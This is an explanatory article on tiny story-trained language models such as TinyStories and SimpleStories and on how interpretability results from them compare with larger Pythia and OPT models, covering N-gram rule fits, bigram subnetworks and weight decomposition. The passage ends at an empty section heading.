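# Tiny language models trained on synthetic stories as stand-ins for larger models in interpretability research

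## What are tiny story models, and why are they compared with larger ones?

A tiny story model is a language model with roughly 1 to 35 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained only on synthetic children's stories, which a larger language model wrote. Eldan and Li trained the best-known ones at Microsoft Research and described them in *TinyStories* (2023). Their models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write several paragraphs of grammatical and mostly consistent narrative. Models more than ten times as large, trained on ordinary text, rarely managed this.

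Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, soon adopted these models. A single graphics processor can train one in about a day, and the parts are few enough to inspect one by one. *SimpleStories* (Finke, 2025) describes TinyStories as a widely used toy setup for the field and reports 23 search results for it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Researchers study a four-layer story model mainly in the hope that some of its mechanisms (parts of the computation that cause an identifiable piece of its behaviour) also occur in models hundreds of times larger, where finding them from scratch takes far more work.

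"Small model" can mean at least three things in this research, and people often quote a result about one as if it held for the others. An algorithmic toy model learns a single formal task, such as modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a third), and its training data contains no sentences. A natural-text model learns from a broad corpus written mostly by people, including web pages, books, code and emails. It may have 14 million parameters or 12 billion. A tiny story model has to learn real English grammar, but its training stories cover a narrow range of subjects, such as parks, dogs and mothers.

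### Inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are all transformers. Given some text, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. For example, after "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for" (Eldan and Li's example), a good model gives "food" a far higher probability than "yesterday".

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. The length of the vector is the model's width, or hidden size. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. A layer's attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head computes a weight for every token up to that point and brings over information in proportion to the weights. A head at the word "she" might draw mainly on "Lily".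 The other half of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It computes intermediate values, called neurons, and each active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to that position. After the last layer, an unembedding table turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a last step converts these scores into probabilities.

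Training lowers a single number, the loss, which for a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The lowest loss in Eldan and Li's main table of story models is 1.18, which means that model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 31%. Their eight-layer model of width 64 has a loss of 2.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%.

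Nobody designs what the heads and neurons do, so researchers have to find out afterwards. Much of that work concerns features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the vectors it computes on a given input) that stands for a recognisable property of the input. Examples in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* include "this text is Python code" and "this text is a Bible verse". Features often fail to line up with single neurons, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one tool for finding them anyway. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum

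$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and the $d_i$ are directions from a large dictionary. Its training pushes nearly all of the coefficients $f_i$ to zero on any one input. The few directions left over are candidate features.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task, such as choosing which character's name comes next. Researchers usually test whether a component belongs to a circuit by ablating it, which means removing it or replacing its output with something uninformative, such as its average, and seeing how the predictions change. Ablation can reveal, for example, that an attention head that always attends to names contributes nothing to predicting them.

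### TinyStories

In 2023, language models of about 125 million parameters trained on natural text, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write coherently for more than a few words. Eldan and Li saw two possible reasons. Coherent English might need a large network, or small networks might be using up their capacity on the enormous range of facts and styles in their training corpora. To find out which, they trained small models on English text with a much narrower range of facts and styles.

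"TinyStories" describes a dataset that began with a list of about 1,500 basic words, roughly the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, sorted into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story, a program drew one word of each type at random and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a short story in very simple words that used all three. One prompt specified "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", along with a dialogue and a bad ending. In the resulting story, thunder brings the roof down on a girl's decorated room. The random words matter because, when asked only for children's stories, the large models produced very repetitive ones even when sampled at high randomness, and a model trained on those would have learned little.

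The released models carry names such as TinyStories-1M, 3M, 9M, 28M and 33M, with extra versions of one and two layers. Eldan and Li scored models like these by giving each about 50 story beginnings, generating ten completions per beginning, and having GPT-4 mark them out of ten like a schoolteacher. A selection of the marks:

| Model | Layers | Width | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
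| Story model | 8 | 64 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| Story model | 8 | 128 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| Story model | 8 | 256 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| Story model | 8 | 512 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| Story model | 2 | 768 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 6.68 |
| Story model | 1 | 1,024 | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.36 |
| GPT-2 small (125M) | | | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | | | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | | | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

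Writing grammatically takes a smaller model than staying consistent with the beginning of the story, and most of the improvement in consistency comes between widths 64 and 128. The number of layers has a separate effect. In a variant of the dataset where instructions precede each story (words to include, a summary of the plot), a two-layer model of width 768 scores 7.97 for following the instructions, while a one-layer model of the same width scores 5.81.

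The GPT-2 rows in the table show that a story model writes better children's stories than a much larger model trained on natural text, but they don't show that the story model has learned more English. The test consists of children's stories, which make up all of the story models' training data but only a small fraction of GPT-2's. The grader is also one of the two models that generated the story models' training data.

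The paper compares individual completions from its models with those of GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on natural text. Each model chose the token it rated likeliest at each step. After "Alice was so tired when she got back home so she went", the 1M model continues with "home", the 2.5M model with "to bed", and GPT2-XL with "outside". In a harder prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog, but her mother says no, so the model has to rule out the dog and have Lily ask for something else. The 2.5M model has her ask her mother for a dog again. The eight-layer 28M model and the four-layer 33M model both have her ask "her dad for a cat". GPT2-XL has the father bring home a Chihuahua.

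The shallow models fail to keep track of people. In one prompt, Alice and Jack meet a girl who introduces herself as Jane and asks their names. The 28M model continues with "I'm Alice and this is Jack". A model with 21 million parameters but only one layer has Jack introduce himself as Jane, and GPT2-XL continues with "Jack and Kate". Eldan and Li concluded from such prompts that factual knowledge depends more on a model's width, while tracking context depends more on its depth.

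These are a couple of dozen hand-written prompts, and the same tables contain many errors. In a prompt where Jack's mother is out and his father is at home, the four-layer 33M model writes that Jack comes in and greets his mother. The 28M model answers "English" when asked what language people speak in France, while GPT2-XL answers correctly. So "reasoning" overstates what the models do, and they are fluent partly because the stories require little knowledge.

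To test whether the models just recite their training data, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories after roughly the first 40% and had the models finish them. Most of the four- and five-word sequences in the new endings occur nowhere in the training set, which rules out plain copying. The models might still reuse whole plots with the details changed, and Eldan and Li acknowledge that they have no good way to measure that.

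### SimpleStories

Wider use of TinyStories revealed its faults. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, included an improved version in a list of wanted projects because, as Finke quotes the list, the dataset was "very formulaic, small, and has unusual unicode characters in it". Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) gave a more principled motive in *Introducing SimpleStories*. They argued that someone interpreting a network has to decide what to look for and how to look for it at the same time, and that random scraps of internet text offer little help in deciding what to look for. Data with a known structure might help more with that decision.

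*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replacement for TinyStories. It reports that 59% of TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time" and about 17% contain "a little girl named". TinyStories also had duplicates, garbled characters, some graphic violence and no labels for what each story was about. The new dataset, SimpleStories, has about 2 million English stories, all generated by the cheaper and newer GPT-4o-mini. Instead of the three words used in TinyStories prompts, each prompt specifies a theme, a topic, a writing style and a narrative device, for instance responsibility, secret societies, lyric and inner monologue. It also asks for a first word with a given part of speech and initial letter, which makes the stories differ from the start. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep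 breath", appears in 7.5% of stories.

The specifications also serve as labels, so a researcher can pull out all the pirate stories, or all the stories about betrayal. The labels vary in quality, so experiments can rely more on topic than on style. When Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini guess the labels from the text of 200 stories, it recovered the topic 49% of the time but the style only 14.5%. Both figures are above chance, and the team treats them as lower bounds.

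The SimpleStories models range from 1.25 million parameters (four layers, width 128) to 35 million (twelve layers, width 512). A GPT-based judge scored them above TinyStories-33M, but the stories may explain only part of the difference. Finke and colleagues also built a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens fitted to the dataset. Replacing the GPT-2 tokenizer with this one, while keeping the architecture the same, raised the coherence score by 26.7 points out of 100. They did not train a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so these results don't show how much the better stories contribute on their own. The two datasets do leave different traces in the weights, especially TinyStories' stock phrases.

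Story corpora also exist in other languages. The SimpleStories team released a Japanese set of the same size, and Halder and Mukherjee's *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) assembled 132,942 stories in 17 Indian languages.

### A trap in the parameter counts

TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters. Finke and colleagues point out that the number in its name excludes the embedding table, whereas the names of their own models, such as SimpleStories-35M, include it. SimpleStories-35M therefore has about half as many parameters as TinyStories-33M, although their names suggest that they are about the same size.

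An embedding table has one row per token, so a vocabulary of 50,257 at width 768 takes $50{,}257 \times 768 \approx 38.6$ million parameters, not counting the layers. In a standard layer of width $d$, the attention heads together use four $d \times d$ matrices and the MLP uses two of size $d \times 4d$, for a total of $12d^2$ parameters. Four layers of width 768 therefore have about 28 million. The table and a small allowance for encoding positions bring the total to 68 million.

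This leaves the "33" unexplained, because the count is only 28 million. The mismatch is proportionally larger for the smallest model, which is named 1M but has only about 0.4 million parameters in its eight layers of width 64. Eldan and Li write that they kept only the 10,000 most common tokens, and an embedding table of that size would bring the smallest model to 1.03 million. The names are probably based on this trimmed table, while the released 33M model includes the full one. This is a guess, because the same calculation gives 36 million for the 33M model, but either way the names are a poor guide to size.

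The right way to count parameters depends on the question. Finke and colleagues recommend counting all of them when looking for the smallest model that writes grammatical English, which seems fair because such a model needs its vocabulary. The layers matter more when comparing mechanisms, because the embedding table is a lookup and the heads and neurons that researchers analyze are all in the layers.

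### Pythia and the idea of a graded series

The larger models in these comparisons usually come from Pythia, a family of natural-text models from the open research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built it for experiments rather than performance (*Pythia*, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens, in the same order, from a large English corpus called the Pile. The Pile draws on 22 sources, which EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card groups into academic writing, web text, prose, dialogue and a miscellaneous category that includes computer code and Enron emails. EleutherAI also released 154 snapshots of each model from successive points in training.

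Such a series is useful because all its models are trained on the same text. If a head that does a certain job exists in Pythia-160M but not in Pythia-70M, the training text can't be the reason. The difference must come from width, depth, a few training settings that vary with them, or chance. Chance plays a part because training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same recipe produce different networks. To study this variation, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with new random starts and a new ordering of the data. Two copies of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their average accuracy and the course of their training were much more alike, except in two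 of the fifty runs, both at 410 million parameters. A claim about what a given size of model contains is therefore safer when it is based on several copies.

The 14M and 31M models were not part of the original family. According to the card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, that model exists because interpretability researchers asked for something smaller with the same training setup. It gives them a natural-text model in the size range of the story models, at least by name. Biderman and colleagues advise using the count without embeddings as the measure of size for most analyses, and by that count the order changes:

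| Model | Training text | Layers | Width | Total parameters | Parameters outside the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | the Pile | 6 | 128 | 14M | 1.2M |
| TinyStories-33M | stories | 4 | 768 | 68M | about 28M (estimate) |
| SimpleStories-35M | stories | 12 | 512 | 35M | over 30M (estimate) |
| Pythia-70M | the Pile | 6 | 512 | 70M | 19M |
| Pythia-160M | the Pile | 12 | 768 | 162M | 85M |
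| Pythia-12B | the Pile | 36 | 5,120 | 11.8B | 11.3B |

More than nine tenths of Pythia-14M's parameters are used for its vocabulary. Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the original Pythia family (called Pythia-19M until EleutherAI renamed the models in January 2023), has fewer parameters in its layers than either of the two largest story models. Pythia models are therefore not always larger than story models when measured by the parameters in their layers.

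### Two changes at once

A large Pythia model differs from a story model in training data as well as size. The text goes from one genre to 22 sources, from the prose of one or two language models to that of a great many people, and from perhaps 450 million words (for SimpleStories) to 300 billion tokens. There are also smaller differences, such as the tokenizer, architectural details and how much text the model can take in. If a mechanism found in the story model is missing from the large one, either size or data could be the reason. Larger networks may solve the same problem in another way, or the problem may rarely arise outside children's stories, in which case a small network trained on the Pile wouldn't have the mechanism either.

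A match between a small story model and a larger model trained on broader text is easier to interpret than a mismatch, because the shared mechanism persists despite changes in both data and size. A mismatch could come from either change, so the two have to be examined separately. Comparing a story model with a Pythia model of similar size changes mainly the data. TinyStories-33M and Pythia-70M suit this comparison because they have 68 and 70 million parameters in total, although they have four and six layers respectively. Comparing Pythia-70M with larger Pythia models then changes only the size. Large models trained only on stories are almost nonexistent. The biggest that Eldan and Li trained had about 80 million parameters, and its scores for grammar and consistency were already almost perfect, so there was little reason to build a bigger one.

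## How much of what they do is local word statistics?

A program can predict the next token by counting which tokens followed the same few tokens in the training text. In TinyStories, "once upon a" nearly always comes before "time", so the program would get this right without keeping track of the story. Researchers call a run of N tokens an N-gram (a bigram for two, a trigram for three) and a prediction taken from such counts an N-gram rule. If tiny story models do little more than apply N-gram rules, then studying their internals mostly reveals which words follow which in children's stories. That could help researchers understand larger models only if those models apply such rules too.

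### Fitting rules to a model's predictions

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how many of a model's predictions such rules can reproduce. An ordinary N-gram rule needs an exact match for the last few tokens. Nguyen's rules are more flexible, because they can treat each token of the context in one of three ways. A rule can keep the token, drop it as if it had never been there, or marginalise it, which means that any token may fill its position. These choices turn the context into a pattern $\alpha$, and the rule gives a next token $t$ the probability

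$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\text{count}(\alpha \text{ followed by } t)}{\text{count}(\alpha \text{ followed by any token})},$$

with both counts taken from the training data.

Suppose the context is "the purple dog". The counts below are invented, and for simplicity only four words ever come next.

| Treatment of "purple" | Pattern | Occurrences | barked | ran | slept | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
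| Keep | the purple dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Drop | the dog | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Marginalise | the (any token) dog | 200 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 |

Marginalising "purple" gives "ran" a probability of 80/200 = 0.4. Now suppose that the model itself gives "barked" 0.25, "ran" 0.45, "slept" 0.10 and "sat" 0.20. Nguyen measures the distance between two predictions $p$ and $q$ as

$$d(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_t |p(t)-q(t)|,$$

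which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. The distance from the model is 0.80 if the rule keeps "purple", 0.15 if it drops the word and 0.05 if it marginalises it. So marginalising fits best, and its top prediction, "ran", is also the model's. A real case from Nguyen's experiments looks much the same. After "Roxy loved to", the model's top prediction is "play", and the closest rule uses a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". The name makes no difference to that rule.

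For the main experiment Nguyen trained a twelve-layer model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories. It is therefore a story-trained model, but several times larger than the tiny ones. The rules use up to seven tokens of context. Nguyen puts the number of distinct rules at 378, although the count that gives the paper's totals for shorter contexts (2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233) would give 610 for seven tokens. For each of about 22,000 tokens in 100 held-out stories, Nguyen found the rule closest to the model's prediction and checked whether the two agreed on the likeliest next token. They agreed in these percentages of cases:

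| Rules allowed | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or marginalise; best rule chosen for each context | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Keep or drop; best rule chosen for each context | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Exact match of the last few tokens; best length chosen for each context | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Longest exact match in the training data, with no choice | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

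People usually quote a figure of 79%, which Nguyen obtained with a slightly different way of choosing the closest rule, measuring closeness by the largest disagreement over any single token. With that method, the best rule also matches 68% of the top predictions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Nguyen trained on Wikipedia.

### Choosing the rule after the fact

Nguyen picked the rule for each context after seeing the model's prediction, so these counts alone could not predict 79% of the model's choices. With hundreds of rules to choose from, some will match by luck. In the extreme case, a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each giving all its probability to its own word, would match every top prediction and explain nothing. Nguyen raises this problem and replies that the average distance to the closest rule also falls, from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with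 seven. Rules that put all their probability on one word would stay far from any prediction that spreads its probability over several. The rules therefore do approximate the model's probabilities, but they don't determine which rule will fit the next context.

The last row of the table is the fairest guide to what simple counting can do, because it doesn't use the model's prediction to choose a rule. It always uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data, and it matches the model 57% of the time (44% on Wikipedia). Nguyen left out better fixed procedures for simplicity, and one of those might well beat 57%. Part of the gap between 57% and 78% comes from the more flexible patterns, but much of it comes from choosing when to ignore a name or an adjective and when to rely on it, which the rules don't specify.

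Nguyen says that the results describe the model's predictions but do not explain them. An explanation would give the reason a particular rule applies in a particular context, so that one could predict the rule in advance. Nguyen also did not look inside the network. It is unlikely to contain the tables themselves, because the table for the longest patterns could have up to one row for each of the 480 million training tokens, three times the number of parameters in the model. Where a rule fits, the network probably computes a similar answer in a more compact way.

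### Text matters more than size

Nguyen also trained models of three sizes for a single pass over each dataset. The best rule's top prediction matched the model's in these percentages of cases:

| Model size | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 77.9 | 63.8 |
| 420M | 77.9 | 64.3 |
| 1.4B | 78.2 | 65.0 |

The larger models predicted the text better. On TinyStories, for instance, they got 66.9% of tokens right, up from 63.2%. But their predictions were no less rule-like. Making the model nine times larger changed the match by about one point at most, while switching from stories to Wikipedia lowered it by 13 or 14 points. The two corpora also differ in size. Wikipedia's is about nine times larger, so it supplies more N-grams to match against. That should have raised the match on Wikipedia, so if anything the true effect of the text is bigger.

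N-gram rules probably account for less of a natural-text model's behaviour than of the behaviour of a story model used as its stand-in, even if the two models are the same size. However, Nguyen's models all have at least 160 million parameters, so the figures for a tiny story model with one to four layers could be quite different.

Some predictions follow N-gram rules much more closely than others. Nguyen trained five copies of the 160M model on the same stories in different orders and compared their predictions on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. When a context was very common in the training data, the copies predicted roughly what its counts would suggest, which is what training rewards. For rarer contexts, agreement between the copies was a better indicator than frequency of how well a rule would fit. Where all five made similar predictions, some rule was usually close to them, even if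 the full context was rare and the rule used only the end of it. Part of this link is automatic, because five different predictions can't all be close to one rule. The same pattern appeared on Wikipedia.

Two models trained on the same text may make the same predictions because they learned the same local word statistics, so their agreement is weak evidence that they share any particular mechanism.

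During training, the model's predictions at first move closer to all of the rules. Later they move away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but keep approaching those that use six or seven. Training for too long can also make the model worse at predicting from short contexts. Nguyen trained a 1.4B model for ten passes over the stories, until it was memorising them. Its loss on the training stories kept falling when it was given the whole context, but eventually rose when it was given only the last few tokens.

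### The dispute over heuristics

It would be good to know whether a story model contains anything besides such rules before spending months reverse-engineering it. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq started an argument about this by admitting to having no idea how GPT-4 can talk, much as a 17th-century scholar would have no idea how a Toyota Corolla can move. Bushnaq wanted the equivalent of "a basic understanding of combustion engines", meaning a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write by hand.

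When one commenter suggested starting with the TinyStories models, another objected that simple rules plus a lot of memorisation could probably reach the same loss. One of the better models in Eldan and Li's paper has a single, very wide layer, and the second commenter thought it was basically bigrams, trigrams and slightly more complicated variants, with no step of reasoning. They argued that fully understanding it might reveal only "a bunch of heuristics" and nothing about GPT-4.

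The objection is partly right about what one layer can do. The heads in a one-layer model see only the tokens themselves, because no earlier layer has processed them. A head can therefore learn that if "Lily" occurred earlier and the current word is "said", then "Lily" is a likely next word, a pattern researchers call a skip-trigram. It can't learn anything that depends on another head's output, which rules out, for example, the usual form of induction head (a head that continues a repeated sequence). But even in a layer with only attention heads, the effect of "Lily" depends on what else is in the context, because a head's attention weights must add up to one and each token it attends to takes weight from the others. Such a layer is therefore not exactly a table of skip-trigrams. Another commenter pointed out that the one-layer story model also has an MLP, whose neurons can respond to combinations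 of tokens. Nobody in the thread measured how much these differences matter.

One participant tried the models and changed their mind the same morning, deciding that the models' English wasn't that bad and that fully understanding one would make a decent research project. The one-layer samples had the same trouble keeping track of people that Eldan and Li had found. In one, a boy called Caleb meets Caleb. A two-layer story about a bear and a bird had perhaps one odd jump. Based on this evidence, a commenter recommended models with three or four layers, which would have at least one layer between the first and last and might contain some small circuits.

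The more interesting reply was that GPT-4 and human minds might also be "a bunch of heuristics". One commenter strongly suspected that this is true of every transformer, except where the task has a simple algorithm that the network can learn exactly, as modular addition does. If so, toy models trained on such tasks are unrepresentative, and a messy story model is a better guide to a large model. I don't think this is enough to make story models good stand-ins, because "heuristics" covers almost anything. Two networks could both consist of heuristics and have none in common, so someone has to check whether the particular heuristics found in story models also appear in larger ones.

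### Bigrams inside larger models

Bigram prediction, which uses only the current token to predict the next one, is the easiest heuristic to check. In story models built with bilinear layers, a simplified kind of MLP, researchers can read bigrams directly from the weights. Standard models don't allow this, so Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, used a search instead. They froze the weights of trained Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and of several sizes of GPT-2. In each model, they looked for a small set of weights that could make bigram predictions when every other weight in the attention heads and MLPs was set to zero. They kept the embedding and unembedding tables in place.

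A subnetwork's score was the correlation between its loss on each token and that of a real bigram table. The best subnetwork scored 0.96 in Pythia-70M and 0.99 in Pythia-1B, while the complete models scored only 0.74 and 0.63. The larger model's predictions are therefore less like a bigram table's, yet a bigram predictor is at least as easy to extract from it. In every model, the score stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights. That is half of the weights in Pythia-70M's layers but only about 1% of those in Pythia-1B's, where even 1.4 million weights gave a score of 0.96. More of the subnetworks' weights were in the first layer's MLP than in any other part of the network.

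The search can also find a bigram subnetwork among random weights. Chang and Bergen replaced all of Pythia-1B's weights with random numbers, except for the trained embedding and unembedding tables. With no limit on the number of weights it could keep, the search still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.63 for the two tables alone. This suggests that much of the bigram information is in the tables, and that a search through a big enough set of random weights can find a way to connect them. Finding a bigram subnetwork is therefore poor evidence that training created one.

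Ablation gives better evidence. When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork from a trained model, the model just repeated a single frequent token, while removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The subnetwork's weights clearly matter, but a model that repeats one token has lost far more than its bigrams. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that these weights predict bigrams in the intact model, and Chang and Bergen don't claim that it does. They do show that in GPT-2 large, the first layer sharply rotates the activations away from the current token and towards the form they take just before the final prediction, which would fit with bigram prediction.

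Their training snapshots also fit Nguyen's results. Pythia-1B's own predictions resemble bigrams most closely early in training and then move away, as the story model's did. The bigram subnetwork keeps improving for over 2,000 steps after that, and a good one still exists at the end of training, although it needs more weights to match the bigram table as closely. This suggests the model keeps its simple statistics and adds to them.

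*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studies single neurons in much larger models, Meta's OPT family, which were trained on natural text and have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Neurons in these models output exactly zero when inactive. The paper counts a neuron as a token detector if it responds to at most five tokens, is active at least 95% of the time when one of them is present, and is hardly ever active otherwise. The 66B model has 5,351 such neurons, most of which respond to variants of a single word. One responds to forms of "weather", and the vector it adds points towards "patterns" and "conditions", as a bigram table would predict. The vector also points away from "weather" itself. Over 80% of the detectors suppress their own trigger in this way, possibly to remove the current word before the model predicts the next.

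Larger OPT models generally have more of these detectors and more neurons that respond to particular three-token sequences. The 350M model is an exception, possibly because it applies a normalising step at a different point in each layer. The 5,351 detectors in the 66B model are only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Voita and colleagues examined only the neurons' activations and output directions. They did not ablate any neurons, so we don't know how much the model relies on these ones.

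Neither team examined story models, so nobody has yet matched a bigram mechanism in a tiny one with a counterpart in Pythia or OPT. The trend in OPT gives some reason to doubt the match would be close. TinyStories-33M has about 12,000 neurons, a third as many as a single layer of OPT-66B, so probably few of them can be dedicated to individual words. Its small vocabulary would reduce the number needed, but it may still have to store much of the same information in neurons shared among many words. In that case, the small and large models would make similar bigram predictions through different mechanisms.

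## How completely can a model this small be explained?

A tiny language model has so few parts that explaining all of it seems feasible. A complete explanation would divide the network into parts, state what each part does and how the parts combine, and give nearly the same predictions when run in place of the network. N-gram rules match many of a model's predictions, but they aren't a complete explanation because they don't describe the computation that produces those predictions.

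*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most thorough attempt to explain a language model of this size. It decomposes a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The transformer was trained on natural text from part of the Pile, so the results may not hold for story models. It is close in size to TinyStories-33M, which also has four layers, a width of 768 and about 28 million parameters outside its embeddings.

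### Splitting the weights into parts

The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works on weight matrices, the grids of numbers that turn one activation vector into another. Each layer of the model has six of them, four in the attention heads and two in the MLP. VPD rewrites every matrix $W$ as

$$W=\Delta+\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activation points in the direction $v_c$ and adds that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets VPD separate mechanisms that overlap in the same neurons. $\Delta$ holds whatever the terms miss, so the total always equals the original weights.

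There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. VPD looks for one in which the model needs only a few parts on any one token. A second network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each part at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, weakening or removing the part should leave the model's prediction unchanged. At 1, the part has to stay as it is. VPD tests these estimates by running the model with altered weights

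$$W'=m_\Delta\Delta+\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^{\top},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1,$$

where $m_\Delta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 0 can therefore have any strength from nothing to full. If the estimates are right, no permitted combination of strengths should change the prediction much.

Testing combinations catches errors that a simpler test would miss. Suppose two parts push the prediction in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would classify both as unnecessary. But removing only one changes the prediction, so VPD has to count both as important.

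The same requirement rules out a decomposition that merely memorises. Someone could invent a separate part for each training text, built to give the right predictions on that text alone, and label it the only important part there. The result would be a giant lookup table unrelated to how the network works. VPD's test would restore the parts invented for other texts at various strengths, and they would spoil the prediction.

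No computer could try every combination, so VPD samples them in two ways. It draws some sets of strengths at random. It chooses others adversarially, which means that an optimiser adjusts the strengths step by step to do as much damage as possible. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the prediction under random strengths | Makes the unimportant parts safe to remove in typical combinations |
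| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the prediction under the most damaging strengths found | Makes them safe to remove in bad combinations too |
| Importance | The sum of all $g_c$, each raised to a power | Keeps the number of parts needed per token low |
| Frequency | Parts that matter on many tokens | Breaks up parts that do several unrelated jobs |
| Leftover | The size of $\Delta$ | Stops $\Delta$ from hiding part of the computation |

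The frequency term is there because two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix. If they never operate on the same token, the importance term does not favor separating them. The frequency term adds a penalty proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a part that is fully important on $n$ tokens. Ignoring the constant factor, the penalty is $14\log_2 15\approx 54.7$ for one part that matters on 14 tokens, but $2\times 7\log_2 8=42$ for two parts that matter on seven tokens each, so splitting the part lowers the penalty.

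### How much of the model the parts reproduce

VPD started with 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, including 848 in the second layer and 3,472 in the last. On average, the model needs 205 of the 9,972 at each token. Each part consists of either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 205 parts amount to between 1% and 3% of the parameters in the layers.

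Bushnaq and colleagues then measured the loss on held-out text while keeping different selections of parts. Apart from the first row, all of these figures leave out $\Delta$:

| Weights | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
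| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

If pretraining compute recovered is 8%, the reduced model predicts only as well as the original did after 8% of its training. The damage looks much smaller when measured by loss. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the actual next token, and the ablations lower this to between 4.9% and 5.8%. The two measures are consistent because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly afterwards, so a small rise can bring it back to its level from early in training.

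The row with a loss of 2.94 comes closest to testing the explanation, because it keeps only the parts of the model that supposedly matter. With those parts alone, the model does about as well as the original did an eighth of the way through training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result for GPT-4 in which an SAE with 16 million features was substituted into a single layer, and the corresponding figure was 10%. VPD does about as well while replacing the weights in every layer. However, the percentage depends on how long each model trained for its size, so it allows only a rough comparison between such different models.

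The adversarial tests turned out worse. They measure how far the altered model's prediction $q$ diverges from the original's prediction $p$, using

$$D(p,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

which is 0 if the two agree exactly. The more steps the optimiser takes, the more damaging the combination it finds:

| Optimiser steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.26 | 40.22 |

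A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\log 50{,}277\approx 10.8$. After 160 steps, the altered model is therefore much worse than uniform guessing, even though the optimiser has changed only parts that VPD classifies as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition shouldn't withstand every such attack. When many mechanisms share the same neurons, the inactive ones add a little noise, and an optimiser can line up thousands of tiny contributions that would normally cancel out. Someone studying the model is unlikely to remove that exact combination by accident. This argument seems reasonable, but the team wants to combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model, and it acknowledges that it doesn't know how robust the parts must be for that to work. For now, the decomposition is better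 evidence about individual predictions than about the model as a whole.

### What remains unexplained

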